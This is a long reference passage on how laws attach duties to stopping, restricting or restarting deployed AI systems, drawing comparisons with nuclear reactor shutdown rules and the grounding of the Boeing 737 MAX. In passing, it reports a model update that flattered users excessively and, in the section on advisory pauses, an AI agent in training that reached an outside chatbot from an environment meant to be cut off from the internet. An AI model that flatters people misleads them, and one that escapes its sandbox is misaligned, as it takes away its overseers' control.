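# Legal duties triggered by changes in the operating state of deployed AI systems

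## How laws tie duties to the state of a running system

Many safety laws attach duties to whether a machine or product is running freely, within limits, or not at all. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred airlines from flying the Boeing 737 MAX, and airlines had to comply even if they disagreed. AI companies mostly make that kind of decision for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), users had been circulating screenshots in which the chatbot praised whatever they wrote, and the company admitted the fault. No authority had ordered the withdrawal, and OpenAI would not have needed an authority's approval to restore the update.

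### The terms and the seven questions

An operating state, such as normal, restricted, suspended or withdrawn, describes whether and how a system may run at a given time. A trigger is a fact or finding that changes the operating state. An automatic duty applies as soon as the trigger occurs, without a new order. A return condition is what somebody must show before a stopped system may run again.

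Automatic duties don't require advanced technology. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of powers to halt machines, describes the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway. When a train stalled, the guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail. The next driver to run over one had to stop, with no discretion. If no further signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

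A worrying fact about a system does not by itself trigger a legal duty. In late October 2026 OpenAI updated the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Infobae reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six metrics, and its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published the findings and kept the new version in service. No statute sets a HealthBench score below which a model must be taken out of service, so the drop did not change what the company was allowed to do.

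The term also covers only systems already in use, which leaves out several of the pauses that AI companies announced in late 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI decided in September not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither decision withdrew a model already in public use.

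Seven questions make it possible to compare a reactor licence with a car recall or an AI statute. They are this reference's own checklist, and no law sets them out in this form:

1. What is the trigger?
2. Who decides that it has occurred?
3. What duty follows?
4. By when?
5. On what condition does the system return to service?
6. Who checks that condition?
7. What sanction applies to someone who ignores the duty?

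California's AI Transparency Act, operative since August 2026, is a small example to which the checklist can be applied. It covers companies that license out generative AI systems able to mark their output as AI-made. Once a company knows that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer include the marking, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The company itself decides whether such a modification has happened. The Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue to enforce the duty. The Act does not answer the fifth and sixth questions, who may authorise a return to service and on what evidence, and Perez found no AI instrument that settles either.

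### Three ways a state changes

A system's legal state can change because a rule written in advance applies, an authority issues an order, or the firm itself makes a decision that triggers legal duties.

Rules written in advance work best where an instrument can measure the danger. In a chemical plant, sensors and shutdown valves bring the process to a safe state (a condition in which stopping or idling does not itself cause harm) when a reading crosses a threshold. Technical standards and operating licences set such thresholds beforehand, so nobody has to justify stopping while the pressure rises. But the rule works only if the signal arrives and someone interprets it correctly. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, several alarms sounded during a leak of toxic methyl mercaptan. Control room operators attributed them to a familiar fault in the pipework, and four workers died.

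Orders suit dangers that nobody foresaw well enough to set a threshold for. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX under a statute that lets it issue emergency orders with immediate effect, which courts review only afterwards. Other American regulators have less power to act without a court. As Perez recounts, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a district court for an order. The environmental regulator can issue its own order when a lawsuit is impracticable, but only for up to sixty days.

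Courts can also block such orders. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A district court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court later held that the district court's ruling had applied only to the first order.

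When the company makes the decision, the law regulates what follows. Under the California statute, a company's decision to revoke a licence for its AI system legally requires the licensee to stop using the system.

China's measures on human-like interactive AI services, which took effect in July 2026, combine all of these mechanisms. Under a rule written in advance, a provider (the company that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name) that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and must store the records. Regulators may order a suspension, and may order the service stopped if the provider refuses to make corrections. A provider that chooses to end a service must notify its users first.

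The Chinese rule on security threats has what this reference calls a self-judged trigger, meaning that the provider that would have to stop also decides whether there is a reason to stop. In day-to-day operation, the rule works much like a voluntary company decision, because a provider that finds no major threat has no duty. But if a threat later turns out to have been real, a regulator can ask what the provider knew and when, and can treat a failure to stop as a breach, which would not be possible if stopping were purely voluntary.

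### Enforceable and advisory

A change of state is enforceable if an authority or a court can compel compliance and penalise refusal. For example, an airline that had carried passengers on a 737 MAX in April 2019 would have broken a federal order. A change is advisory if no authority can compel it and there is no penalty for ignoring it, even if the company takes it seriously.

OpenAI's training pause of autumn 2026 was advisory in this sense, though it concerned models in training, not deployed ones. The company stopped training its most advanced models in late September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment meant to have no internet access, and resumed in October. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI intends to train without internet access until it feels that it has adequate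 safeguards. OpenAI chose the trigger, judged that it had occurred, set the condition for resuming and decided when it had met that condition, and anyone who thought the pause too short could only object.

Most instruments that govern AI either don't address stopping a system or do so only in advisory terms. Perez reviewed forty and found a binding stop requirement in seven. That count is a little harsh, because the forty include five sets of company commitments, which nobody would expect to bind, and thirteen US state statutes on companion chatbots. Without these, the figure is seven of twenty-two. The twenty-two still include well-known texts that provide for switching a system off but have no legal force, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

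### How a model reaches its users, and what each stop reaches

An enforceable order can still fail to achieve its purpose, because different people may be running the same AI model in many places.

A model's core is its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Providers of closed models keep the weights private and run the model on servers they control. Users send requests over the internet, through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Some providers also let cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft resell access from their own data centres. Deployers, organisations such as banks or hospitals that use an AI system in their own work, build their products on these connections. Providers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

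There are four kinds of stop. A suspension is temporary, and the system should return to service if it meets the conditions. A rollback replaces the running version with an earlier one. A withdrawal ends the supply of a product but may not affect copies already in use. A recall is meant to correct, retrieve or disable products that users already have. Each regime defines recall differently, and the EU's AI Act extends it to disabling a system that deployers already have.

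| Where the model runs | Suspension | Rollback | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own servers | Provider stops answering requests, from everyone or from chosen accounts | Provider loads the earlier version, and users get it without doing anything | Provider closes the model for good | Adds little, since users hold no copy |
| Cloud reseller | Reseller must act, or the provider must have kept a means of cutting it off | Reseller must still have the earlier version | Reseller stops selling access | Reseller deletes or returns any weights it holds |
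| Deployer's product | Deployer switches the feature off; other deployers carry on | Possible only if the supplier still offers the earlier version | Deployer stops selling the product | Deployer disables it for existing customers |
| Downloaded copy | Only the holder can do it | Holder must choose to change versions | Hosting site deletes its file; existing copies remain | A request, unless an authority can find the holder and order it |

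A provider can quickly and almost completely stop the use of a model that runs on its own servers, because each answer is a new act of supply. The provider can also restrict the model without switching it off. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists options that include blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering outputs, cutting the model off from outside tools and forbidding high-stakes uses, with removal from the market as the most severe. One service can therefore be in different states for different customers. OpenAI's October update, for instance, changed the main model for free users but not for those on the Plus and Pro plans. This works only as far as the provider can tell its customers apart. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort users by nationality,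 so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Even a provider's stop is less complete when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks through other software. The program that drives an agent usually runs on one firm's server and the model on another's. Perez points out that if the provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still go through. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find another route. If the deployer shuts down its own server, the model keeps running for other customers. None of these stops recalls an email already sent or reverses a payment already made.

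Stopping a system can also harm the people who depend on it, which is one reason providers hesitate. O'Brien and colleagues noted that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, so neither had built up many dependent products. They worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model once businesses had built on it, and that in certain industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. They proposed arranging fallback systems beforehand and letting safety-critical customers keep access where the danger allows it. Providers also face more pressure to decide that the problem is solved, and so to meet the condition for returning the system to service, the longer dependent users have to wait.

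These duties are hard to enforce on downloaded copies of a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which is a real barrier to casual misuse, but publishing weights is irreversible and developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. Developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), and models often go through several rounds of modification in different jurisdictions. An authority could still order a hospital or a bank to stop using its copy because it knows where to find them, but it has no comparable power over an anonymous user with a rented server.

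### Why a status page has no legal effect

Providers commonly run a status page, a public page listing which of their services are working. If a provider marks a model there as suspended, that label describes the model's status on the provider's own servers, but perhaps not on a reseller's. It creates no new duty for a deployer, even one holding a copy that still runs. If the model comes back an hour later with nothing fixed, a regulator has no breach to act on, because nobody set a condition for its return.

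The label gains legal effect only if something outside the page, such as a contract or statute, refers to it. O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to write the right to restrict a model into their agreements with customers. That would protect the provider if a customer complained about losing access, but it would not oblige the provider to keep the model off, and the parties could change the terms at any time. A statute goes further because neither party can waive it. California's statute requires licensees to stop using an AI system once their license is revoked, whatever the provider's website shows.

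## Nuclear reactors: shutdown duties written into the operating licence

In the United States, a nuclear reactor's operating licence imposes legal duties when the reactor's state changes. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches technical specifications to each licence. They set out the limits the plant must stay within, the safety equipment that must work, and what the company must do, and by when, if the plant falls short. If a backup generator breaks down, the crew on shift already knows how long it has to fix the machine before it must shut the reactor down. This duty applies without an order from the NRC, which may not yet know about the fault.

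The requirement comes from section 50.36 of the federal energy regulations (*Technical specifications*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations). Each company must derive its specifications from the plant's safety analysis, the study of how the plant would behave in an accident. In an example from an NRC training text, a safety analysis that assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch leads to a specification with the same limit. Once the NRC approves the specifications, they become part of the licence. The amended licence for Unit 2 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania requires the company to "operate the facility in accordance with" them, so breaking a specification also violates the licence.

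The NRC also publishes model specifications for each main reactor design. The figures below come from its 2021 *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants*. The model has no legal force until the NRC writes it into a plant's licence, as it did for two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. Individual plants may have different numbers.

### Modes, limits and clocks

The specifications divide a reactor's operating states into six numbered modes, which the crew can tell apart by measurement.

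| Mode | Name | What defines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | Chain reaction running, power above 5% of the maximum |
| 2 | Startup | Chain reaction running or close to it, power at 5% or less |
| 3 | Hot standby | Chain reaction stopped, coolant at 350°F (177°C) or hotter |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Chain reaction stopped, coolant between 200°F and 350°F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Chain reaction stopped, coolant at 200°F (93°C) or cooler |
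| 6 | Refuelling | Fuel in the vessel, with at least one of the bolts on its lid loosened |

A reactor needs several shutdown modes because its fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Reaching a safe state takes many hours, and the cooling equipment has to work throughout.

The specifications list the equipment that must work and the readings that must stay in range in each mode. These minimum requirements are called limiting conditions for operation. A plant needs one for anything in four categories: instruments that detect damage to the reactor's cooling circuit, starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, equipment that the analysis relies on to control an accident, and anything else that experience or risk calculations have shown to matter for public safety. If the plant fails to meet a limiting condition, section 50.36 requires the company to shut the reactor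 down or take whatever remedial action the specifications permit.

A table beside each limiting condition sets out the permitted actions. It lists the ways the plant could fall short, what the crew must do in each case, and the deadline for doing it, called the completion time. That period normally starts when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant doesn't meet the condition.

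Emergency diesel generators, for example, power the safety equipment if the plant loses its connection to the grid. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday the senior operator finds one of a plant's two diesels broken. By 10 a.m. the crew must check that the grid connections are available, and repeat the check every eight hours. By 9 a.m. on Tuesday it must establish that the other diesel doesn't have the same fault, or start it to show that it runs. It has until 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours after the finding, to repair the broken one. If it misses that deadline, the reactor must be in hot standby by 3 p.m. that day and in hot shutdown by 9 p.m. If the crew finishes the repair at 5 p.m., it can stop the shutdown.

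The time for repairs gets shorter as the plant loses more of its backup:

| What has failed | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| One grid connection | 72 hours |
| One diesel | 72 hours |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours to restore one |
| One diesel and one grid connection | 12 hours to restore either |
| Both diesels | 2 hours to restore one |
| Three or more of the four | None: the default shutdown rule applies at once |

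The default rule, numbered 3.0.3 in the model, covers failures that no table anticipates, and cases where the crew hasn't done what a table requires and the table says nothing further. The crew must begin acting within one hour. The reactor must reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37, all counted from when the rule first applies. For example, if a table allows seven days to repair one pump but has no entry for two, the crew must start shutting down when a second pump fails. This default is probably the system's most useful feature for anyone drafting rules about a technology whose failures are hard to list, because it requires a shutdown when the tables don't cover a failure.

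The time limits also have a loophole. A plant with two safety systems could keep running without meeting the limiting condition or reaching a time limit, as long as it repaired each system just after the other failed. The model specifications describe this possibility and require companies to cap the total time the condition goes unmet.

### Who decides that a limit is broken, and who allows a restart

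The senior operator who decides when the clock starts works for the company, so the company is judging itself. Compulsory scheduled tests are a check on that judgement. In the model, the crew starts each diesel about every 31 days and confirms that its voltage and frequency settle within stated ranges. Every 18 months or so, the crew runs it for at least 24 hours. Failing or skipping a test counts as failing the limiting condition, even if the machine would have passed the skipped test, so a company can't avoid a shutdown by not testing.

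Applied strictly, that rule could shut down a healthy reactor because someone overlooked a scheduled test. The model therefore lets a crew that discovers a missed test wait up to 24 hours, or the normal interval between tests if that is longer, before declaring a failure, as long as it has good reason to expect the equipment to pass. The crew must assess the risk if it waits more than 24 hours.

After a shutdown over broken equipment, the company decides when to restart and doesn't need the NRC's permission. It repairs the equipment, tests it and declares it working. The specifications generally forbid moving up to a mode whose requirements the plant doesn't meet, although the company can sometimes do so after a risk assessment.

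Safety limits are stricter. They protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material, and they cover things like fuel temperature and coolant pressure. Automatic devices must act before a reading reaches a safety limit. If a reading exceeds one during operation, under the model the crew has one hour to bring it back and put the reactor in hot standby. After that the company can't restart without formal NRC authorisation. Lochbaum (2013) explains this rule in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, written for readers of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the industry. The NRC therefore has to approve restarts only after the most dangerous failures, not after every broken pump.

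### Reports to the regulator

Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the company must also notify the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown that the specifications require. It must report again immediately if the plant's condition gets worse, and keep a communication line open if the NRC asks. If the crew repairs its diesel within the 72 hours, no required shutdown begins and the four-hour deadline does not apply.

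The company must file a written report within 60 days of a completed shutdown, or of any operation that the specifications prohibited. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the report to cover the cause, the manufacturer and model of each failed part, the planned corrections, and any similar events at the plant that the company knows of. Companies don't have to file one for breaches of purely administrative requirements, or for a late test that the equipment then passed. The NRC's newer rules for commercial reactors, in Part 53 of the same regulations, keep the four-hour deadline, according to the eCFR.

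### Departing from the licence in an emergency

Fixed rules can be dangerous in unforeseen situations, but until the early 1980s American reactor operators had no legal way to depart from them. The NRC noted in a 1982 proposal that the regulations allowed no departure from a licence under any circumstances, although obeying the licence in an emergency could prevent an action needed to protect the public.

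Section 50.54(x) of the NRC's regulations lets a company depart from its licence without asking first if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies the companion provision, under which a licensed operator of sufficient rank must approve the action. The company must tell the NRC within an hour and explain its decision in writing within 60 days. The power is hard to abuse unnoticed because the regulator will examine any decision to use it.

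### When shutting down is riskier than running on

Even without an emergency, meeting the licence's time limit can make the plant less safe. According to the NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), the agency has long regarded full-power operation and cold shutdown as the two safest modes. Moving between them changes temperatures, pressures and equipment, and can itself cause problems.

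An older NRC analysis, known as Issue 59, compared shutting down a plant whose safety equipment had already failed with keeping it running. The result depended on how likely the shutdown was to interrupt the feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. If the plant kept running, the feedwater would be lost only if it failed for an unrelated reason. Operating data recorded 39 losses of feedwater in 66 reactor-years, or 0.58 a year, which is about a 0.5% chance in any three days. By this rough arithmetic, if shutting down has more than a 0.5% chance of interrupting the feedwater, waiting three days for a successful repair is safer.

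The agency can issue a notice of enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce a particular requirement for a short period. To get one, the company has to show that it couldn't reasonably have avoided the problem, that it understands the cause, and that temporary precautions will offset the added danger. Under the guidance, notices aren't available for planned maintenance or for operation beyond a safety limit.

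The risk test involves a simple calculation:

added probability of core damage = (yearly frequency with the equipment broken − yearly frequency with everything working) × length of the extension in years

The guideline figure is 5 in 10 million. Suppose, as an invented example, that a broken diesel generator raises the expected frequency of core damage from 1 in 100,000 a year to 4 in 100,000. The increase is 3 in 100,000 a year, so the extension would reach the guideline after about six days. A second guideline, for large early releases of radioactive material, is ten times stricter. The staff don't treat either figure as a pass mark, and they also weigh factors the model can't capture.

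The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to grant an extension, with the agreement of the reactor office at headquarters. The company usually makes its case by telephone, and NRC staff carry out their own risk assessment. If the existing time limit expires before the NRC decides, the company must start shutting down. Extensions beyond five days should be rare, and the NRC can end one early for any reason.

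A notice of enforcement discretion doesn't make the operation lawful. Earlier NRC guidance treated a company operating under one as violating its licence, but the agency chose not to act on the violation. The company must still file its reports, and the NRC normally penalises any earlier violation that caused the problem. The NRC also publishes the letter granting or refusing the request. These conditions matter because a regulator that can suspend a rule will face pressure to do so whenever the rule is expensive to follow.

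### Why companies comply, and how the limits have loosened

Three things make it hard for companies to ignore these duties. Most of the limits are measurable, which leaves little room to argue about whether a diesel generator reached the right voltage or whether 72 hours have passed. The NRC also has resident inspectors at the plant, who check a company's requests for enforcement discretion against its records and equipment. Finally, the Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to suspend or revoke the licence, without which the plant can't earn anything.

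The NRC issued a violation to the Byron plant in Illinois over changes to how often the company tested certain equipment. By then, more than 80% of American reactors had moved such test intervals into a programme that the company controls, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks*. Byron had made 14 changes under its programme, and the dispute was over whether each one also needed a formal review under a separate regulation. If the violation had stood, more than 270 changes across the industry would have needed that review. The NRC eventually accepted that they didn't. The institute is the industry's lobby group and was a party to the dispute, but the case shows that companies contest the details of these rules, sometimes successfully, including who sets the test schedule.

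The completion times have loosened too. The industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) asked the NRC to let plants of the Combustion Engineering design stop at hot shutdown in many cases where they previously had to continue to cold shutdown. The request, *Change in Technical Specifications End States*, lists the benefit as "Shortens Outages". The TSTF made a matching request for Westinghouse plants. The diesel rule described above now stops at hot shutdown, although the model's generic examples still include cold shutdown within 36 hours. The NRC also prepared a standard way for Combustion Engineering plants to extend the repair time for one part of the containment spray system, which cools the reactor building after an accident, from 72 hours to seven days.

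The biggest change is the risk-informed completion time, which lets a plant with an approved programme calculate its own deadline, up to 30 days, from a model of its risks. For the diesel, this could replace the 72-hour deadline. The company must recalculate whenever the plant's condition changes, within 12 hours if the change is unexpected. If the new deadline has already passed, the shutdown clock starts.

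There is a good argument for calculating the limit. The 72-hour limit is the same whether the rest of the plant is in perfect condition or has several other machines out for repair, while a calculated limit can account for the difference. It could also prevent shutdowns that add more risk than they remove. But the company runs the calculation and saves money whenever the result is a longer limit. An inspector can check a 72-hour limit with the control-room log and a clock, but checking a 19-day limit requires examining the risk model, the failure rates used in it and the list of equipment that was out of service at the time.

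## Aircraft: the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus software rollback

Reactor operators follow limits that the regulator approved before the plant started up. Aviation has fixed limits too, but when a fault appears in a design that is already flying, the authority writes a new rule for it. Officials must also decide whether the aircraft may keep flying in the meantime, and their decisions vary. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, American officials identified a dangerous fault but kept the type in service until another one crashed in March 2019. In November 2025, European officials ordered airlines to remove a software version from Airbus A320-family aircraft before their next flight, after a single incident in which the autopilot stayed on throughout.

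### Directives, emergency orders and tolerable faults

Regulators usually act by issuing an airworthiness directive, a rule that requires operators to inspect or repair a particular product or change how they operate it. The FAA issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance and expects the same condition in others of the same design. Under the regulations in the eCFR, an operator that hasn't met a directive breaks the law each time it uses the aircraft. The FAA (2001) explained when it proposed rewriting these rules that each flight is a separate violation, so an airline that flies one unrepaired aircraft six times a day for a week commits 42 violations.

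The duty to comply with an airworthiness directive falls on the operator, even if another firm does the maintenance. AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, describes a flight school that had flown aircraft without complying with directives. The FAA found the school responsible and noted that its repair station had no duty to warn it when the work would be due. An operator can ask the FAA to approve an alternative method of fixing the problem.

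The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and takes comments before issuing it. In an emergency it can skip that step if it finds good cause. It then sends the directive to every owner and operator it knows of, who are bound by it once they receive it, and later publishes the text to bind everyone else. Each directive sets its own deadline. The strictest is "before further flight", which grounds each affected aircraft until the required work is done.

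The head of the FAA can issue an emergency order of prohibition under section 46105(c) of title 49 of the US Code if they decide that a safety emergency requires immediate action. The order can ground an entire aircraft type before anyone knows what is wrong with it. The FAA must then immediately begin a formal proceeding about the emergency, but the statute sets no deadline for finishing it.

Small faults don't usually ground an aircraft. Each airline has a minimum equipment list, approved by the FAA, which sets out what equipment may be out of order at departure, for how long, and with what precautions. It serves much the same purpose as the completion times in a reactor's licence. The list can also become stricter after an accident. When the FAA let the 737 MAX return to service, it barred airlines from dispatching the aircraft with certain systems out of order unless they had tightened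 their lists.

### The Lion Air crash changed only the flight manual

On 29 October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Suspicion soon fell on flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too steep. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure that angle. If the sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

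The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November and published the text a month later as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018). The directive gave operators three days to add a procedure for unwanted nose-down movement to the flight manual. The FAA estimated the cost at one hour's work per aircraft, or $3,825 for all 45 on the American register. It called the directive an interim action and said it might consider further rules if a final fix was found.

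By then the FAA had found an unsafe condition that was likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. That finding legally triggers an airworthiness directive, but the regulations don't specify the remedy. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it chose to require a change to the flight manual.

The agency's analysts then predicted that, if nobody fixed the software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have at least 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one for every 320 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* converts this to roughly one crash every two or three years. The reactor regulator's staff compare their risk figures with a published guideline, but no statute or regulation set a number of predicted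 crashes at which the FAA had to ground an aircraft.

The decision to keep flying looks less strange given how long officials expected to wait. On 27 November 2018 a Boeing official told the pilots' union at American Airlines that the software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". At one crash every two and a half years, the expected number of crashes in six weeks is about 0.05, and the fleet was still far smaller than the 4,800 aircraft used to calculate that rate. But the FAA didn't approve the new software until 17 November 2020, 103 weeks later. Over that period the same rate gives about 0.8 crashes. The case for waiting depended on a repair date that nobody had promised, and the interim directive had no expiry date to force the FAA to review the decision.

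The estimate also relied on an optimistic assumption about pilots. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA had concluded that 99 crews out of 100 could follow the new procedure and react within ten seconds. Boeing had evidence that should have prompted someone to test that figure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the fault and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing mentioned the session in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. One session can't establish a failure rate, but the FAA appears to have had too little support for assuming 99% success, especially as Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals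 with the agency's approval.

Steve Dickson, who ran the FAA by the time the estimate became public in December 2019, defended the decision to Congress. According to Aerospace America, he said the agency had believed the November directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that what the agency learned after the Lion Air crash had raised no serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

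### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The next day, China's regulator stopped the country's airlines from flying the type. The FAA meanwhile sent other authorities a notice about its work on the aircraft, including progress on the planned fixes. The Flight Safety Foundation listed Ethiopia, Indonesia, Australia, Singapore, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that had also acted by 12 March.

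That evening the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended the aircraft across Europe. It needed both an emergency airworthiness directive and a separate safety directive for foreign airlines flying into, out of or within the EU. In the safety directive, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), EASA reasoned that "it cannot be excluded that similar causes may have contributed to both events", without claiming to have evidence of a common cause.

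The FAA wanted stronger evidence before grounding the type in the United States, and on 13 March it believed it had enough. Its grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), cites wreckage showing how the Ethiopian aircraft was configured just after takeoff, together with refined satellite data on its flight path. The agency found enough similarity to the Lion Air flight to justify investigating a shared cause. The shared cause was still only a suspicion, but it was based on physical evidence.

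The order covered American airlines anywhere in the world and everyone else in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing but not take off again. The FAA could permit flights without passengers, for instance to reach a storage or repair base. Individuals and small businesses that disobeyed faced a civil penalty of up to $13,333 a flight. A pilot could be fined up to $1,466 a flight or lose their licence, and an airline could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The order would last until the FAA decided that the emergency no longer required it.

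The FAA's evidence probably doesn't explain the change on its own. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the order a retreat because the agency had been reaffirming the aircraft's safety while dozens of countries grounded it. *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes* (Reints, 2019) reported that President Trump announced the decision himself. Boeing also recommended a grounding that day. According to Business Jet Traveler, the company said it still had full confidence in the aircraft and wanted to reassure the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these pressures influenced the decision.

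The technical case for grounding the 737 MAX was also stronger after the Ethiopian crash than after the Lion Air crash. The FAA had responded to the first crash by changing the flight manual, reasoning that pilots who knew the right procedure could handle the malfunction. Four months after it sent out that procedure, another crew crashed in similar circumstances. The manual change no longer looked like an adequate remedy, and Boeing's permanent fix wasn't ready.

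The FAA had reasons to insist on data, since accidents often have causes specific to one aircraft or crew, and grounding a type on every suspicion would strand passengers needlessly. That argument works quite well for the three days in March but is much weaker for the previous November, when the FAA already had Boeing's analysis showing how a single bad sensor reading could lead to a crash. The FAA then lacked a rule requiring a minimum response to what it knew. Reactor licences contain such a rule, which by default requires a shutdown when no listed remedy fits.

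### What the 737 MAX had to show before it returned

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The statute told the FAA to begin a proceeding immediately, but the agency did not publish its proposed conditions for return until 6 August 2020, nearly 17 months after the order. It received about 230 comments and issued the final version on 18 November as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). Operators had to complete this work on each aircraft before it could go back into service:

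| Required work | What it changed |
|---|---|
| New flight-control software | MCAS needs readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off for the rest of the flight. It acts only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and pilots can overcome it with the control column alone. |
| New display software | Pilots see an alert when the two sensors disagree. That alert hadn't worked on most of the fleet. |
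| Revised flight manual | Pilots get new checklists for unwanted nose-down movement and for sensor failure. |
| Rewiring | Certain wires that control the horizontal tail sit further apart. |
| Sensor test | The operator checks the angle-of-attack sensors on each aircraft. |
| Readiness flight | The operator flies each aircraft once before returning it to service. |

Pilots also needed special training, including time in a full flight simulator.

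An independent board examined both Boeing's redesign of MCAS and the FAA's review of it. Its members came from the US Air Force, NASA and a government transport research centre, along with FAA specialists who hadn't worked on the original approval. The board listed the findings that had to be resolved before the aircraft returned to service, and the FAA reported that all of them were resolved to the members' satisfaction. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU joined the FAA in testing the new procedures with airline pilots of varying experience.

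Cancelling the grounding order alone would have let unrepaired aircraft fly. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) therefore ended the order for existing American aircraft when the new directive was published, on 20 November. From then on, the directive grounded any of those aircraft that hadn't had the required work. New aircraft would have the changes before they received their first certificates. The FAA relied on international aviation law to restrict access for foreign aircraft if their home authorities accepted anything less safe.

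Other authorities weren't bound by the American decision. EASA (2020) declined to adopt the FAA's directive and proposed its own. On 27 January 2021, its return-to-service directive, *Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 (MAX) Aeroplanes* (2021), replaced its suspension of foreign airlines' flights. For about ten weeks, a repaired 737 MAX could legally carry passengers in the United States but not into Europe.

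Two other Boeing groundings also ended only when the required work was done. In 2013, after lithium-ion batteries caught fire on 787s, the FAA grounded them until airlines modified the battery system by a method it had approved. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737-9 in flight, the FAA required airlines to inspect similar aircraft, again by an approved method, before flying them again. Neither directive set a date after which an aircraft could fly without the work.

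### The Airbus rollback of November 2025

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 operating JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed engaged, the aircraft lost a little height, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. The aviation news service ch-aviation reported in *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) that Airbus had found intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depended on. EASA (2026) traced this weakness to a software update in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch.

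Airbus acted first. On 28 November, in its *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), it told airlines to restore the earlier software version before the next flight. It estimated three hours' work per aircraft and warned that EASA would probably issue an emergency directive the same day, which could ground any aircraft without the earlier version restored.

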